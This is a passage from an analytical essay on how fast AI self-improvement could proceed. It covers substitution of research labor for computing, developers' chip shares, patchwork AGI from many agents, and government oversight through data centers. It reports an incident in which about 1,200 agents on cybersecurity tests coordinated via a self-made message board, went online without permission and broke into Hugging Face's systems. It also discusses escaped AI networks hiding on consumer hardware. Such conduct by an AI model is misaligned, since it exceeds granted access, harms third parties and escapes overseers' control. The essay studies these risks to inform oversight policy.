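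Neither number deserves much confidence. They rest on 27 yearly observations from four companies. Whitfill and Wu also had no figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company and year, and the second estimate depends on that number. Epoch AI has since estimated that OpenAI used most of its development computing in 2024 for experiments and other research rather than final training runs.

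Ho and Whitfill considered a middle case with ρ = 0 but two thirds of the weight on computing power. Doubling the labor then raises the total research input by only 26%. This cuts the central estimates of the returns to research effort to about a third, from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6, which is too low for the loop to accelerate with a fixed stock of chips. The same historical data can thus support either acceleration or no acceleration.

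Forethought has several replies. Most estimates of ρ come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied only about twofold, whereas a takeoff would multiply labor by thousands or more. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. Doubling software efficiency lets a developer run twice as many experiments at a given capability level on the same chips. Over the past decade, training runs grew faster than the world's supply of chips, so developers could run fewer near-frontier experiments, but software progress did not slow.

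The reply about past progress is the most persuasive because it concerns AI research directly, but it is incomplete. Developers' computing power grew enormously over that decade, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that some software improvements help only at large scale. Part of what looks like software progress may therefore have come from the growth in chips, which would be absent in a purely software-driven takeoff.

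Forethought's best guess for ρ is between −0.2 and 0. In what it calls a rough research note, it estimates a 10 to 40% chance of a hundred-thousandfold gain in effective training computation within a year on existing hardware. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing mixed and want more data.

The table suggests that a large initial speed-up is easier to defend than a long one, unless research labor is as poor a substitute for experiments as Whitfill and Wu's second estimate implies. With a hundred times today's research labor, values of ρ from −0.4 to 0 all give a pace between 4 and 10 times today's. The results diverge widely only after labor has grown far more than that.

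*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates AI that does the same research tasks more cheaply from AI that can do tasks only people could do before, but leaves out the computing power needed for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats running experiments, running AI researchers and training new models as separate uses of computing power, any of which could run short of it. Chan and colleagues estimate that one frontier developer's chips could run the equivalent of millions of top human researchers, but using them all this way would leave none for experiments.

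### How many developers could lead

At the end of 2025, no developer had a commanding share of the world's AI chips. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of the chips that the five best-equipped developers used, whether owned or rented. The last column assumes that 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, median | 90% interval | Share of world total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
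| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta's AI laboratory | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

OpenAI's figure is fairly solid, because the company disclosed its power capacity, and a separate calculation based on its cloud spending gives almost the same result. Anthropic's is weaker because, as Epoch AI explains, it relies mainly on a memo about Anthropic that OpenAI wrote for its own investors.

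By these numbers, at least five developers had enough chips to compete, and the largest had less than three times as many as the smallest. But rental contracts can change the order quickly. In spring 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 site, about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Counting that capacity under Anthropic instead would leave SpaceXAI with about half its total in the table and put Anthropic close behind Google DeepMind.

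The leading AI companies can't increase their computing faster than the world total for long. In an Epoch AI scenario, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI computing and quadruple their computing every year while the world total triples. Their share would pass 80% within five years. If the world total instead grew by a factor of 2.6 a year, as Epoch AI estimated for the year to mid-2026, their share would pass 80% in a little over three years.

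After that they could grow only as fast as factories produce chips. Epoch AI calculates that for them to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. A trillion dollars is almost 1% of the world's output, so after three doublings investment would reach nearly 8%. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. A takeoff that relied on hardware would therefore have to involve the whole economy, as Hanson expected.

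Concentrated hardware leaves room for several leading developers, but better software could give one of them a large lead without any new chips. If OpenAI, with 11% of the world's AI computing, made its software ten times as efficient and kept the method secret, it could do more than everyone else combined. Rivals would probably catch up, as they have so far. But if progress became ten times as fast, a rival four months behind would lag by more than three years of progress at today's pace. Ord cites this widening gap as a reason self-improving AI makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

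### Why change could look sudden in everyday devices

Companies train AI models centrally and deploy them widely, which suggests how a takeoff would look to most people. The following account is an inference from this pattern, and no one has measured it.

When a developer replaces the model on its servers, every phone, speaker and office program that calls it can gain new abilities the same day, with no change to the device. OpenAI's products have around a billion users, according to Epoch AI, and many other companies build services on the same few models. Models that run locally take slightly longer to spread. A 4-gigabyte model takes about five minutes to download at 100 megabits per second, and a phone maker can send it to hundreds of millions of phones within weeks.

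The developer would have seen the new abilities grow over months of training and testing, while someone at home would see only the update. If the improvement were large enough and many appliances used the model, our artifacts might seem to have suddenly wakened, as Vinge put it, although the new abilities had not developed in the appliances.

Several things would soften the effect of upgrading a model that many devices share. Developers often release models to a few customers first, server capacity limits how many people can use a demanding model, and a device's hardware limits what it can do, so a washing machine with a better model would still only wash clothes. Any serious flaw in the shared model would also reach all the devices at once.

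### Intelligence from many interacting agents

The most developed modern alternative to a takeoff inside one project is the idea that general intelligence could arise from many AI agents working together. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis. By AGI, artificial general intelligence, they mean a system that can perform any task people routinely perform. They work at Google DeepMind, one of the developers best placed to build such a system centrally, and they think AI safety research has paid too little attention to the patchwork possibility.

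In one example, a user wants a financial report that no available agent can write alone. A coordinating agent has one agent find news and company filings, a second extract the figures and a third write code to analyze the trends, then combines the results. With enough agents of different kinds, such a network might handle every task that people do, even though no single agent could.

The economic argument is that a frontier model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses will buy cheaper specialized models and software that directs work among them. Standard protocols for agents to communicate make this easier. The transition could be gradual, or sudden if someone introduces much better coordinating software, and it might go unnoticed because no single system would have changed. This is close to Hanson's view of intelligence as something an economy does.

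Part of the argument is already dated. In 2025 Tomašev and colleagues pointed out that most models failed at software tasks that take a person more than about three hours. According to Chan and colleagues, the best systems of 2026 complete AI research tasks that take experts hours to days. As a single model becomes able to do more, there is less need for a group to fill its gaps, though the argument from cost remains.

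The limited evidence so far mostly suggests that groups of agents don't become collectively intelligent by themselves. *Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) placed test agents on MoltBook, a platform with over two million AI agents, to find out whether the community could reason together, combine information or hold a basic exchange. It found "a stark absence of collective intelligence". The agents achieved little together because they hardly built on one another's work. Conversations rarely went beyond a single reply, and most replies were generic or off topic.

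Agents with a common goal can do much better. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in 2026 in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete separately. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board they had set up, got onto the internet without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No one had designed the group to do this, but each agent was already highly capable, so the incident doesn't show general intelligence arising from weak parts.

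In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) go further than Tomašev and colleagues. They argue that an intelligence explosion is already under way in groups of agents and in teams of people and AI. Their examples include a "society of thought" that debates inside each reasoning model. This stretches the meaning of "group" to include a single model, which a developer trained in a data center.

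Agents also run mostly in data centers. An agent's program may be on someone's laptop while the model that makes its decisions is on a server. Tomašev and colleagues themselves say that the intelligence of such a collective would depend on the available computing power. In the earlier example, one H100 served 64 users of an 8-billion-parameter model at once. At that rate, a million agents writing continuously would need about 16,000 H100s, or 3% of what the Project Rainier campus had at the end of 2025. Agents belonging to thousands of different companies could therefore all run in one building.

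A patchwork AGI could also run partly on personal devices. This is the current idea closest to digital Gaia, though the models would still come from data centers.

### Oversight and power

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) notes that governments can easily detect sites that draw hundreds of megawatts, and that only a few organizations control them. Cloud companies also record how much computing power each client uses and how much data it moves, as *Transformer* reports, so they know who is renting enough for a large training run. To stop a dangerous run, a government would have to deal with perhaps a dozen companies, rather than with everyone who owned an appliance, as it would have under digital Gaia.

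Large data centers provide something like a central point of control even in a slow takeoff. This differs from a common view of slow takeoffs, which *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes as allowing time to prepare but having "no real locus of control", because competition among many parties determines the outcome. Decentralized training could make data centers less useful for control if it ever reached the scale of frontier runs.

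The same is largely true of AI systems that escape their operators. Chan and colleagues warn that these systems might form lasting networks outside anyone's control. Small models could hide on gaming PCs, but a model the size of DeepSeek R1 needs something like a server with eight H200 chips, and training a successor would take a large cluster. To grow more capable, such a network would need data centers, whose operators could look for it there.

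From outside, a data center where AI systems do research looks much like one where they answer customers' questions. Developers also use their newest systems internally before releasing them, so Chan and colleagues warn that outsiders might not notice even extensive automation of research. They suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report how they divide spending among human researchers, experiments and AI labor. Those figures would also help settle the dispute over how far labor can replace computing power. For emergencies, Chan and colleagues want governments, data center operators and AI companies to prepare ways of pausing particular research jobs.

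The few organizations that oversight depends on also gain power. Chan and colleagues argue that existing checks work only while no one can vastly outthink and outmaneuver everyone else. A state with a modest lead in AI might turn it into a decisive military advantage, for example in cyberattacks. If AI also took over the work of officials and soldiers, anyone trying to seize power would need fewer people to cooperate. Regulation carries a related danger because a government able to halt research at every company could slow all but the one it favors.

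Cheaper training over slow links is unlikely to reduce this concentration soon. Kryś and colleagues expect the largest operators to keep leading because they can adopt any improvement that smaller groups invent and apply it to more chips. Tomašev and colleagues propose taxing excessive accumulation of computing power, tying every agent's identity to a legal owner, and automatically slowing a network of agents when its activity surges. Most of these measures would need the help of the companies that run the servers, including those that would owe the most tax.
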